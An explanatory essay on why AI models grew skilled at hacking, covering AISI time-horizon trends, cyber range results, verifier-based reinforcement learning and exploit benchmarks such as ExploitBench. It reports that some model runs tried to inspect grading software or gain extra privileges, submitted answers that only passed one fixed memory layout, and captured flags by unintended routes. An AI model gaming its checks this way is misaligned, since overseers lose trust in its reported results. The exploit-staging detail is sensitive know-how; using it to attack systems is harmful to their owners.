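# Why AI Became Good at Hacking: Verifiability and Its Rival Explanations

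## How fast AI cyber ability has grown and what needs explaining

Large language models can now find and attack flaws in software with little or no human help. In early 2024, the best available models could barely complete security exercises meant for beginners. By the end of 2026, two models had taken over a simulated company network that security professionals had hardened against attack. Much of the public record comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023 that tests new models, often before their release. Researchers broadly agree that the change was fast but disagree about its cause. One popular explanation is that models are easy to train to hack because a computer can check whether an attack worked.

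### The basic terms

An online shop might show each customer an invoice at a web address ending in the invoice number. If the shop never checks who is asking, anyone can read a stranger's invoice by changing the number. The missing check is a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software that lets someone make it do something its owner did not permit. A small program that uses the missing check to collect other people's invoices is an exploit, because it turns the flaw into unauthorised access. Researchers call finding the flaw discovery and writing the program exploitation, and a model can be much better at one than at the other.

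Now suppose a teacher sets up a practice copy of the shop, hides a secret phrase in one invoice and asks students to bring the phrase back. This is a capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge. Marking it takes no judgement because a program can simply compare two strings of text. A program that checks in this way whether an attempt succeeded is called a verifier. If the teacher builds a simulated company around the shop, with staff accounts, file servers and several connected networks, the exercise becomes a cyber range, where an attacker has to chain many steps together.

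A language model could get good at the invoice exercise in two ways. Pretraining, the first stage of training, teaches it to predict large amounts of text and code, some of which describes flaws of this kind. Later, its developer may use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model attempts tasks many times and training reinforces whatever led to the attempts that a verifier accepted. This requires a training environment, which packages the practice shop, the task and the verifier together.

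### The time-horizon trend

The simplest way to track progress is to give every model the same exercises and count successes. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* reports that the success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from 9% in late 2023 to 50% about two years later. No model could complete AISI's expert-level CTF challenges before April 2025. A year later, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, succeeded on them 73% of the time.

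Success rates are a poor measure of how fast ability is growing, because they stop at 100% and a rise from 9% to 50% doesn't correspond to any obvious growth rate. AISI therefore also estimates a time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, describes the method. AISI estimates how long a human expert would need for each task in a "narrow" suite of self-contained exercises. It timed experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on expert guesses for the rest. It then runs a model on all the tasks and calculates the task length at which the model would succeed 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, that length was 16 minutes.

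To get a growth rate, AISI takes the most capable models at each date and fits an exponential curve to their horizons. If the horizon at the starting date is H₀ and the doubling time is d months, the horizon after t months is

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d).

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, or growing by a factor of about 2.8 a year. In February 2026, it estimated that the doubling time since late 2024 was 4.7 months, or a factor of about 5.9 a year. Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then came in well above both trends. AISI said it could not tell whether they marked a new, faster trend or a one-off break from the old one.

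The 4.7-month estimate doesn't depend heavily on any single model: leaving one out moves it no lower than 4.1 months and no higher than 5.0. But the fit includes few models, and the November fit included even fewer, so part of the drop from 8 months to 4.7 may reflect how little data the November estimate had. Estimates for the most capable models are less certain, because the longest task in the suite takes a human 12 hours and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, and GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time. When a model passes every task, the suite can give little more than a lower limit on its time horizon.

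For these results, AISI deliberately limited each model to 2.5 million tokens per task (a token is a word or piece of a word) and simple supporting software. Without the token cap, the newest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon for them. The cap keeps models comparable over time, but the results understate what recent models can do, because those models gain the most from extra tokens.

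A separate study by Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, gives some idea of the size of that effect. It used 291 tasks and ten professional security experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, at a 50% success rate, rose from 3.1 hours with two million tokens to 10.5 hours with ten million. A horizon quoted without its token budget is therefore a poor guide to a model's capability. The article also reports that Lyptus found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. The growth rate is better supported, because two groups using different tasks and success thresholds both found a recent doubling time of around five months, and Lyptus too found that growth had sped up.

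### Results on the ranges

Short, separate tasks don't test intrusions in which each step depends on the one before, so AISI built its ranges to do that. "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. "Cooling Tower" simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Both ranges contain a deliberately planted route to the goal and have no defenders.

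A harder range followed in the second half of 2026. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes it as a simulated research company with stronger security controls and no planted route. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. Two OpenAI models solved it the first time AISI used it. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the run counts for those models.

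| Range | Model | Attempts solved from start to finish | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | AISI, April 2026 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | AISI, May 2026 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | AISI, May 2026 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | none | AISI, April 2026 |
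| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 | AISI, May 2026 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none | AISI, December 2026 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | Constantin, December 2026 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | Constantin, December 2026 |

With ten attempts each, the gap between three solves and six could easily be luck. The average number of steps completed is a better guide to how large the advance on "The Last Ones" was. In April, Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. That is a clear gain, but a smaller one than "first model to solve the range" suggests. All-or-nothing scoring generally makes gains like this look larger, because a model that fails at the last step scores the same as one that fails at the first.

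The same caution applies to the Zero Energy result, where OpenAI's models went from solving no runs to solving every finished run within one generation. But AISI also saw the two Astra models form hypotheses, design experiments to test them and build their own tools, which it had not seen on its earlier ranges. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run for GPT-6.2 Astra, and lists the conditions that made the test easier than a real intrusion. OpenAI's safeguards were off, no human team was watching the network, and a misconfigured router let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant to keep out of reach at the start. The task was also narrow, since the models had to recover one administrator's password hash (a scrambled form of the password), which a program can check.

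Range results have a further weakness as evidence about causes. In July 2026 AISI compared open models, which anyone can download, with the leading closed ones. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* notes that the ranges cannot show whether a model fails because it lacks cyber skill or because it cannot keep a plan going through a long attack. Some of the rise on the ranges may therefore come from general gains in persistence and planning that are not specific to security. Mythos Preview failed "Cooling Tower" in April after getting stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the range, so the result is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

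Progress has also been uneven across the parts of an attack. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models for cyber risk, compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on short, separate challenges. The average success rate rose from 85% to 100% in vulnerability research and exploitation, but only from 51% to 52% in evasion, which means avoiding detection. Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. An explanation of why AI became good at hacking has to allow for some parts of hacking improving much less than others.

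### Whether the Mythos jump was exaggerated

Anthropic considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. It gave access to selected organisations under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair flaws in important software first. Sceptics replied that GPT-5.5 scored about as well on many tests and that its release had caused no catastrophe. In June, the research organisation Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and reached different conclusions about exploitation than about discovery.

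On exploitation, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the straight-line trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). Epoch AI thinks the sceptics were misled because some comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview that really was close to GPT-5.5, and because many of the tests were too nearly saturated to separate two strong models, which newer benchmarks such as ExploitBench could do.

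The review is persuasive that a jump occurred, but less persuasive about its size. The two intervals overlap, and much of the gain comes from four sources: ExploitBench, a similar benchmark called ExploitGym, AISI's ranges, and a set of smart-contract attacks that Anthropic itself designed and ran.

Discovery is harder to judge, because no unsaturated benchmark measures the ability to find vulnerabilities in source code. Epoch AI instead counted the serious vulnerabilities that 21 notable organisations recorded. The count exceeded its 2025 baseline by 142% in April and by 262% in May, just as Mythos Preview reached Glasswing's members. But the programme also came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and if many organisations suddenly pay for a thorough search, they will find more flaws even if the tool hasn't improved. The October figures in the Center for AI Safety's *AI-Driven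 Cybersecurity Issues Heighten Fears of “Hackpocalypse”* are hard to interpret for the same reason. It cites Google research showing that monthly vulnerability disclosures had doubled during 2026. Google attributed the rise to AI, but people searching harder could also increase disclosures.

The closest thing to a controlled comparison is curl, a widely used piece of code for transferring data, whose maintainers had already run several AI scanners over it. Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability in curl and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no sign that it did better than the earlier tools. This is only one project, and curl is among the most heavily audited in the world, so there may not have been much left to find. But the result fits Epoch AI's overall view that earlier models were already very good at finding vulnerabilities, and that Mythos Preview's advantage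 in finding them is mostly that it is better at sorting real flaws from false ones. Part of that advantage seems to come from writing exploits, since a working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real.

So the sharpest change in the spring of 2026, and the one with the best evidence behind it, was in building exploits.

### Cyber compared with software work in general

AI time horizons on software tasks have grown about as fast as those on cyber tasks, which doubled every 4.7 months. METR, a research non-profit, measures the software time horizons. AISI fitted METR's data in much the same way as its own, at 80% reliability and starting from OpenAI's o1-preview in late 2024, and found a doubling time of 4.2 months without Mythos Preview and 4 months with it.

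The figures to compare are 4.2 months for software and 4.7 for cyber, since both leave out Mythos Preview. On those numbers, cyber ability grew slightly more slowly than software ability, but the difference is too small to take seriously because removing one model can bring the cyber figure down to 4.1 and the two fits use somewhat different models. Still, nothing in the record up to February 2026 shows cyber ability growing faster than software ability.

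Cyber ability may have begun to move ahead of software ability in the spring of 2026, but the evidence is thin. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were far above the cyber trend, while adding Mythos Preview to the software data hardly changed the doubling time there. However, AISI has given no cyber doubling time that includes the two models, and one extra point seldom moves a fitted curve very far. The upper error bars on both models' cyber horizons are also very wide.

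The matching growth rates also don't show what drives the growth. Hacking and programming ability would grow at about the same pace if hacking ability were mostly a by-product of programming ability. They would also do so if developers trained both by trial and error against automatic checks, since a program can test whether an attack works as readily as whether code works. AISI's finding fits both explanations, so distinguishing them requires a case where one cause is present and the other is absent.

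AI has also progressed quickly in other fields, so whether cyber is "ahead" depends a good deal on what it is compared with. AISI reported very rapid progress in every domain it tested, and in 2024 it tested the first model to outscore biology PhD holders on its question set. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems, and achieved a perfect score on ExploitBench.

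### Three questions and five candidate causes

Discussions of AI hacking often conflate three questions that need different kinds of answer: why AI is so good at hacking, why its ability rose when it did, and why it advanced further in cyber than in other fields, to the extent that it has.

A cause that was present all along can help explain how good models are at hacking, but it cannot by itself explain why they began improving faster. Public archives of code and security research, for example, existed well before 2024, and a model that had learned nothing from them would presumably be a worse hacker. Explaining the acceleration requires something that also changed. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, are one candidate, because AISI measures the faster trend from their arrival. But several other things changed in the same period, including the amount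 of money going into AI coding tools, so the timing alone does not establish that reasoning models were the cause.

The question about other fields is stricter still, because the answer must be something that cyber has and the slower fields lack. A cause that cyber shares with programming could explain why AI improved faster at both than at, say, legal work, but not why it improved faster at cyber than at programming, if it did.

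Researchers and commentators have proposed five main causes. The first is verifiability. A program can check whether an attack worked, so developers can train models on hacking by trial and error at very large scale. The second is training data, since the internet holds a great deal of public code, vulnerability reports and worked CTF solutions that models learn from in pretraining. The third is transfer, where training on one kind of task improves performance on another. Some people argue that models became better hackers because they became better programmers. The fourth is commercial demand, which may matter because customers pay well for coding tools, giving developers a reason to invest in skills that hacking also uses. The fifth is heavy spending by companies and governments on AI bug finding, which raises the number of flaws found and may also improve the ability itself where the money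 funds training.

These causes can act together, and some probably depend on each other. Trial-and-error training has nothing to reinforce if a model never succeeds, so it works best on a model that already knows something about security from pretraining. Commercial demand can improve a model only by funding its training. Dividing the credit into percentages is therefore risky. If two causes are both necessary for most of the gain, removing either would remove most of it, so their shares would add up to more than 100%.

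## Automatic success checks as the cause

The verifiability explanation attributes the rise in hacking ability to trial-and-error training against a verifier, which developers do after pretraining. People disagree about how much of the rise came from this training and whether it had to involve hacking at all, though hardly anyone disputes that the method works.

### The training loop

The practice shop, with its secret phrase hidden in one customer's invoice, can serve to show how RLVR works on a security task.

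1. The developer packages the shop, the instructions and a few tools, such as a command line, into a training environment that resets to the same state each time.
2. The model attacks, say, sixteen fresh copies of the shop. Its output is partly random, so the attempts differ.
3. The verifier compares the text that each attempt brings back with the hidden phrase.
4. An attempt that matches earns a reward of 1, and any other attempt earns 0.
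5. The training algorithm adjusts the model so that the choices in the rewarded attempts become more likely and the choices in the others less likely.

The developer then repeats the cycle on this shop and on many other tasks. Lambert, one of the researchers who named the method, writes in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this training makes the model do reliably what it originally did only now and then. He says that RLVR may go over the same problems hundreds or thousands of times, whereas ordinary training on worked examples goes over them once or twice. Nobody has to show the model a correct attack, so in principle it can find methods that no human wrote down.

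### When the loop teaches anything

The last step needs a contrast between better and worse attempts. Many RLVR methods score each attempt against the average of its batch, so a batch in which every attempt fails, or every attempt succeeds, leaves the model unchanged. Suppose the model succeeds on each attempt with probability p and makes k independent attempts. All of them succeed with probability p^k and all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of a batch that holds both successes and failures is

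P(mixed) = 1 − p^k − (1 − p)^k.

For batches of sixteen attempts this gives:

| Chance of success per attempt (p) | Chance that a batch of 16 is mixed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 1.6% |
| 0.01 | 15% |
| 0.1 | 81% |
| 0.5 | over 99.9% |
| 0.9 | 81% |
| 0.999 | 1.6% |

A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts therefore learns nothing from about 98 in 100 batches of sixteen. Larger batches help, but slowly. This model would need about 1,700 attempts per batch to have an 81% chance of at least one success, which a model that succeeds once in ten attempts gets from sixteen. No batch size helps a model that never succeeds, so a verifier is useful only for a model that already succeeds sometimes.

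At the bottom of the table, where the model almost always solves the task, practice teaches it almost nothing, so the developer needs a steady supply of harder tasks. The formula gives the chance that a batch contains something to learn from, not how much the model learns, and it assumes that an attempt either succeeds or fails, with no partial credit. Developers can raise p before the loop starts by beginning with easier tasks or by first training the model on worked examples.

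### Verifier's law

In 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei turned the idea into a general rule in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. He proposes that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is both possible to solve and easy to verify. He lists five properties that make a task easy to train on: people agree on what a good solution is, checking one takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result tracks the solution's real quality, and solutions can be ranked by quality.

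Exploitation has the first three properties with little extra work. The attacker either can read the forbidden invoice or can't, a program can check this in moments, and a developer can run thousands of copies of the shop at once. The last two take work, because a simple check can reward the wrong thing, and checking for a hidden phrase gives no credit for getting close.

Wei's evidence is that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has so far solved most of them. But he also observes that a hard-to-verify benchmark would have difficulty becoming popular. If researchers mainly build tests from checkable tasks, most of the tests that AI passes will be checkable, whatever caused the progress. The law also gives little indication of when AI will solve a task. It applies only to tasks that are "possible to solve", and in the formula above, p can stay at zero for years even when a task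 is perfectly checkable.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar argument in *Verifiability*, published in November 2025. He asks whether an AI can practise a task, which requires that it can start again after a failure, make many attempts, and have them rewarded automatically. On tasks without these properties, AI has to improve through imitation or by generalising from other training, which he considers weaker. He thinks this is why progress is "jagged", with models better than most experts at some tasks and poor at others that look easier.

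Karpathy later applied the argument to hacking in an April 2026 post, which the software developer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog. He contrasted OpenAI's voice mode, which gets easy questions wrong, with its best coding model, which can find and exploit vulnerabilities. Although Karpathy is a leading advocate of the verifiability explanation, he does not think it is enough by itself. He attributed the progress in coding and hacking both to verifiable rewards and to business value, saying that most of the team is working on these skills because they are valuable to business customers.

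### What a good verifier requires

The obvious verifier for a security task checks for a crash, because a flaw in how a program handles memory will often make it crash, and a computer can detect that automatically. *Teaching AI to Find Real Vulnerabilities* (Brumley, 2026) explains why crash detection makes a poor reward. David Brumley is a professor at Carnegie Mellon University and the chief AI and science officer of Bugcrowd, a security company that sells training environments to AI developers. He therefore has a commercial interest in the answer, but his reasons are specific enough to judge on their merits.

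A crash shows that something went wrong, but not that an attacker could take control. Real programs also tend to contain several flaws, so if every crash earns the same reward, a model can collect it by finding the easiest flaw repeatedly. The developer could tell the model which flaw to look for, but that removes most of the searching, which is part of the skill. If only the flaw the designer had in mind counts, a model that finds a different, real flaw gets nothing. Brumley reports that half of the hand-built challenges in the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, contained flaws their designers did not know about, despite a contest-design budget that he puts at $60 million.

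Brumley prefers to ask the model for every flaw in a program and require an input that triggers each one. The verifier runs the inputs, groups those that trigger the same flaw, and scores the model on how many of the flaws it found and how many of its submissions were valid. Any previously unknown flaw that the model proves is added to the answer key. Grouping is the difficult part because crashes that look different can come from the same mistake.

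Hidden phrases have a similar weakness. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's results on ExploitGym, where a model has to exploit a given vulnerability and retrieve a flag. Mythos Preview captured 226 flags, but only 157 of them through the intended vulnerability. Claude Opus 4.6 captured 36, 15 of them as intended. In training, a verifier that checked only the flag would have rewarded all of these attempts equally. An unintended route is still a real attack, so the reward isn't wasted, but the model may not be practising the skill the designer meant to teach.

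ExploitGym deals with this by having another model judge which vulnerability an attempt used. Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, object that a model judge can be biased or mistaken, and that it adds noise to the reward if a developer trains on the benchmark. Their own benchmark needs no judge and uses 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the part of Chrome that runs code from websites. The model receives a description of the vulnerability and the patch that fixed it, and has 300 turns to build an exploit with V8's normal defences switched on. Each turn is a round of thinking followed by one use of a tool.

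ExploitBench checks for 16 capabilities in five tiers, with Tier 1 the highest, rather than giving a single pass or fail. The table shows how many of the 41 vulnerabilities each of four models exploited well enough to show at least one capability in each tier, in the best of three runs without extra prompting. The sandbox is a defence that confines a flaw in V8 to one region of memory.

| Tier | What the verifier confirms | Capabilities | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 |
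|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | The input reaches the faulty code | 2 | 41 | 41 | 40 | 41 |
| 4 | The input triggers the flaw | 3 | 37 | 27 | 23 | 24 |
| 3 | The exploit controls objects or memory inside the sandbox | 4 | 35 | 13 | 16 | 12 |
| 2 | The exploit reaches or locates memory outside the sandbox | 5 | 21 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | The exploit redirects the program or runs the attacker's own code | 2 | 18 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

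The verifier for the middle tiers works by challenge and response. To test whether an exploit can read memory, for example, it puts a random number in memory and checks whether the exploit can report it. It repeats the test three times with the memory rearranged, and the exploit has to pass every time. Lee and Brumley's audit found 429 submissions that contained a fixed memory address, which would have worked for only one arrangement, and none of them earned credit. The system also blocked attempts in other runs to inspect the grading software or gain extra privileges. With a weaker verifier, training could have rewarded some of this behaviour.

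Partial credit also lets a model learn from attempts that don't complete the exploit. Suppose an exploit has four stages, and the model has a 10% chance of completing each stage it reaches. It then completes the whole exploit once in 10,000 attempts on average, and a batch of sixteen attempts has a 0.16% chance of containing a success. If the verifier also rewards completing the first stage, 81% of batches contain at least one rewarded attempt. This could save a lot of money, because a run by Mythos Preview cost $204 on average. At one success per 10,000 runs, each success would cost about $2 million, although a developer running its own model would pay less than a customer.

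How far ahead Mythos Preview looks depends on the scoring. It ran the attacker's own code on 18 of the 41 vulnerabilities. GPT-5.5 did so on none under the same conditions, and on one when it ran in Codex, OpenAI's coding software. Cheng and colleagues also include runs in which the model received automatic reminders, and they count 21 for Mythos Preview and two for the only other model that succeeded. The gap is smaller in the average number of capabilities, which The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* gives as 9.90 out of 16 for Mythos Preview and 5.51 for GPT-5.5. Most of the difference is at the sandbox. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026), a later paper on exploit-writing agents, counts runs that reach Tier 2 or above separately because several public models get as far as Tier 3 and then struggle.

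Some V8 flaws lie in the component that translates JavaScript into fast machine code as it runs. They produce wrong code but rarely a crash, so crash detectors tend to miss them. No public model reached Tier 3 on any of these flaws, though Mythos Preview exploited three of them. The public models' failure would fit the verifiability explanation if they had mainly practised on flaws that a crash reveals. But Lee and Brumley offer the simpler explanation that these flaws are harder, since exploiting them requires reasoning across several stages of translation and about their timing.

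ExploitBench cannot have caused the Mythos jump, since it came out in May 2026, after Anthropic had announced the model in April. Scores after May are harder to interpret because Lee and Brumley published the environments openly, kept no vulnerabilities back for a hidden test, and designed the benchmark for training as well as testing. The perfect score that OpenAI claimed for GPT-6 Astra in September could therefore reflect general ability, practice on the same tasks, or both.

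### Direct and indirect versions of the claim

Verifiers could have made models better at hacking in two ways. Developers may have Run RLVR directly on cyber tasks, or they may have improved hacking indirectly by running it on ordinary programming, where automatic tests show whether code works, with the resulting skill carrying over to security.

People often confuse the direct and indirect versions of this explanation. The popular argument is the direct one, that hacking is easy to train because attacks are easy to check. If the indirect version is the full explanation, models would have become better hackers even if nobody could check an attack automatically, because they gained the skill from programming tasks, which could be checked. The difference matters in practice because a developer could leave cyber tasks out of its training but could hardly leave out programming.

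There is good evidence of some direct training. Brumley says his team supplies some partner companies with up to 10,000 training environments a month, built from vulnerabilities in open-source software. In the article launching ExploitBench, Bugcrowd says it already does this work with some of the leading AI labs, and that its environments train models to find, trigger, exploit and patch flaws and to review new code for them. Here a seller is describing its own product, and it doesn't name the labs or the models. Brumley also doesn't claim full credit for the progress. Still, developers presumably wouldn't buy environments at that rate without training on them.

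Whether direct training produced the biggest jump is much less certain. The best-known argument that it did is a blog post by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, written soon after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. He suspects that Mythos Preview was the first model to receive serious reinforcement learning on cyberattacks, and that this training accounts for most of the improvement. He labels the post highly speculative and says he has no inside information.

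Millidge's main evidence is that the gains in Anthropic's published results are uneven. Mythos Preview improved hugely on cyber tests, substantially on software engineering and less on most other things, and existing models still beat it in some areas. Millidge thinks that a larger pretraining run produces broad, modest gains, whereas a sharp gain in one skill usually means that a developer has built environments for that skill and trained on them, as he believes happened earlier with mathematics and coding competitions. Anthropic was also well placed to do this because it already had the infrastructure for training coding agents, and it had cyber tasks from years of safety testing that it could convert into training environments.

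The unevenness is a good reason to doubt that pretraining scale alone produced the jump. It is much weaker evidence for direct training, because a modest general improvement can look like a spike on a task with many steps. If an exploit takes ten steps and a model gets each one right 80% of the time, it completes the whole exploit 11% of the time. At 95% per step, it completes the exploit 60% of the time. An improvement of 15 percentage points on each step therefore raises the success rate for whole exploits more than fivefold. Anthropic has said that it did not explicitly train Mythos Preview for these skills.

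Millidge argues that a model needs enough skill to succeed occasionally before RLVR can begin, and that training on software engineering supplied that skill. On this account, programming raised p in the formula, and practice on cyberattacks produced the remaining gains. This combined explanation is more plausible than either claim alone, but harder to test because it predicts gains in both programming and hacking.

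He also predicted that existing open models could reach a similar level within about a year if given the same kind of training, because in his view the main constraint was the supply of training environments, not model size. OpenAI claimed a perfect ExploitBench score only five months later. This is weak evidence for his theory, because a rival with comparable resources might well have caught up whatever the cause. A more direct test would be to add only cyber RLVR to an existing model and measure what changes. Researchers have begun to do this with small models.

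### Verifiers as an aid to search

A verifier can also help after training, when someone uses a model to attack a program. *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (Heelan, 2026) describes an example. In January 2026, security researcher Sean Heelan gave agents built on Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 a previously unknown vulnerability in QuickJS, a small program for running JavaScript. Across six scenarios with various defences and goals, the agents produced more than 40 different exploits. GPT-5.2 solved all six scenarios, and Opus 4.5 solved four.

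Most of the solutions took less than an hour. Heelan allowed 30 million tokens per run, which cost about $30 with Opus 4.5. In the hardest scenario, the agent had to write a file after Heelan had removed the program's own means of doing so and turned on several layers of protection. GPT-5.2 solved it in just over three hours with 50 million tokens, which cost about $50, or closer to $150 including his other parallel runs.

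Heelan concludes that exploit writing is becoming industrialised, meaning that an organisation's output will depend on how many tokens it can buy rather than how many hackers it employs. He thinks a task can be industrialised only if an agent can search for a solution without human help and has a fast, accurate verifier. His own verifier checked whether QuickJS had done something it normally cannot do, such as starting another program.

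A verifier lets a user run a model many times and keep an attempt that works. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then at least one of n independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. A model that succeeds 5% of the time therefore has a 92% chance of at least one success in 50 attempts. Without a verifier, the user would have 50 candidate exploits and no quick way to tell which ones work. Verifiability can therefore make a model a more effective hacker even if its developer never used a verifier in training.

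More searching cannot be the whole explanation, though. AISI limited every model to 2.5 million tokens per task when it estimated time horizons. The horizons still doubled every few months, so the models were getting better at working within the same token limit.

Heelan acknowledges that his experiment has limits. QuickJS is far less complex than the engines in Chrome and Firefox and has at most a tenth as much code. The agents also got past its protections through known gaps, although the solution to the hardest scenario was new to him. He is less confident about the parts of an intrusion where the agent cannot search for a solution in advance. A failed exploit on a practice machine uses a few tokens, but a wrong move inside a company's network may alert the defenders and lose the agent its access for good. The company's network lacks the property Karpathy calls being able to start again,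 which may help explain why Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra had hardly improved on its predecessor at avoiding detection.

### Why decades of automatic checks did not produce AI hackers

The main objection to the verifiability explanation is that automatic checks are much older than capable AI hackers. For decades, CTF organisers have scored contests by comparing strings. Brumley recalls high-school students climbing the scoreboard of picoCTF, a large online contest, in 2016. That same year, in the final of DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, automated systems repaired their own software and attacked their rivals' under automatic scoring. This raises the question of why models were still failing beginner exercises in early 2024 if easy checking makes hacking trainable.

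Part of the answer is that automatic checks did produce automatic bug finding wherever random attempts could produce a first success. Fuzzers have worked this way for many years. They feed programs huge numbers of altered inputs and record the ones that cause a crash. A random change to a file will sometimes crash a program, but it will almost never produce a working exploit, so even a perfect automatic check for exploits had almost no successes to select.

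Language models were in the same position until recently. Lambert notes that, according to several sources, reinforcement learning for reasoning became practical with the leading models of about 2024. He takes this as a sign that models first needed a certain level of underlying ability, which fits the formula. If better pretraining raised a model's success rate on some set of exercises from 0.1% to 10%, the share of useful batches would rise from 1.6% to 81%, and a verifier that had been almost useless would start to help.

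Early training methods were probably an obstacle too, along with weak models. Researchers were already rewarding language models for correct answers in 2022 and 2023, but Lambert says this earlier work either did not scale as later methods did or improved skill in mathematics and coding while weakening other abilities. Training methods and models improved at about the same time, so it is hard to say which of the two had limited progress.

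This reply preserves the verifiability explanation but narrows it. Attacks were as easy to check in 2016 as in 2026, so checkability alone cannot explain why the improvement came when it did. Something had to raise the success rate first. Millidge suggests it was programming skill. Lee and Brumley point to another source. The agents they observed seemed to draw on patterns of flaws and ways of building exploits learned from their training data, much as a human researcher would learn them from reading.

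## Public code and vulnerability write-ups in the training data

What Lee and Brumley saw fits the wider explanation that models hack well because they were pretrained on decades of published security work. The strong form of this explanation is that models recall answers they have already seen. If so, they should do much worse on flaws made public after their knowledge cutoff. The weaker form is that models learned general methods from that work and can apply them to new flaws.

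### What the public record holds

Most of the record is code. Open-source projects publish their programs and usually the full history of changes, with the programmer's note on each one. When a programmer fixes a vulnerability, the history shows the flaw beside its repair. If the online shop with the missing check were open source, its history would contain the fix, a few added lines that check whether the customer owns the invoice, perhaps with the note "stop users reading other people's invoices".

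Fixes for real vulnerabilities are often small. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built from 1,507 known vulnerabilities, in which a model has to write an input that triggers a given flaw. The median fix changed seven lines in one file, while the median project had 387,491 lines. A small patch can still reveal a lot about the flaw it fixes. In a post on recently patched flaws, Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview built 8 working exploits across 18 recent Firefox patches, though the model was given the patches and did not need to remember them.

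Public vulnerability write-ups include the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue, which began in 1999 and gives each publicly known vulnerability a number and a short description. Wang and colleagues point out that such reports often lack an input that triggers the flaw. Google's OSS-Fuzz, which continuously fuzzes open-source software, fills part of this gap by storing the triggering input for every flaw it finds. It also checks whether the fix worked.

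Complete exploits are probably much scarcer than published flaws. Google offers $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit for a V8 flaw, even if the flaw is already public and fixed. It would have little need to pay if people routinely published exploits for known flaws. CTF players add another kind of material, since many publish explanations of how they solved a challenge.

The size of the whole record is hard to state, but collections that researchers have drawn from it give a sense of scale.

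| Collection | What it holds | Size |
|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz | Flaws found since 2016, with triggering inputs | Over 13,000 flaws in more than 1,000 projects |
| ARVO | OSS-Fuzz flaws packaged so that others can reproduce them | Over 5,000 flaws |
| CyberGym | Flaws with a description, a triggering input and a fix | 1,507 flaws in 188 projects |
| SCONE-bench, original version | Blockchain programs that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025 | 405 programs |
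| NYU CTF Bench | CTF challenges | 200 challenges |
| Cybench | CTF challenges from four competitions | 40 challenges |

Developers say little about how much of this data they train their models on. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview lists public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data generated by other models, but does not specify how much of the training data is security material.

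### What a model can learn from it

Pretraining teaches a model to predict text. To predict a security fix from the earlier code, the model has to learn which code needs a check and what the check looks like. Over thousands of fixes, this could teach it to recognise classes of bug, such as a missing permission check or the use of memory that the program has already released.

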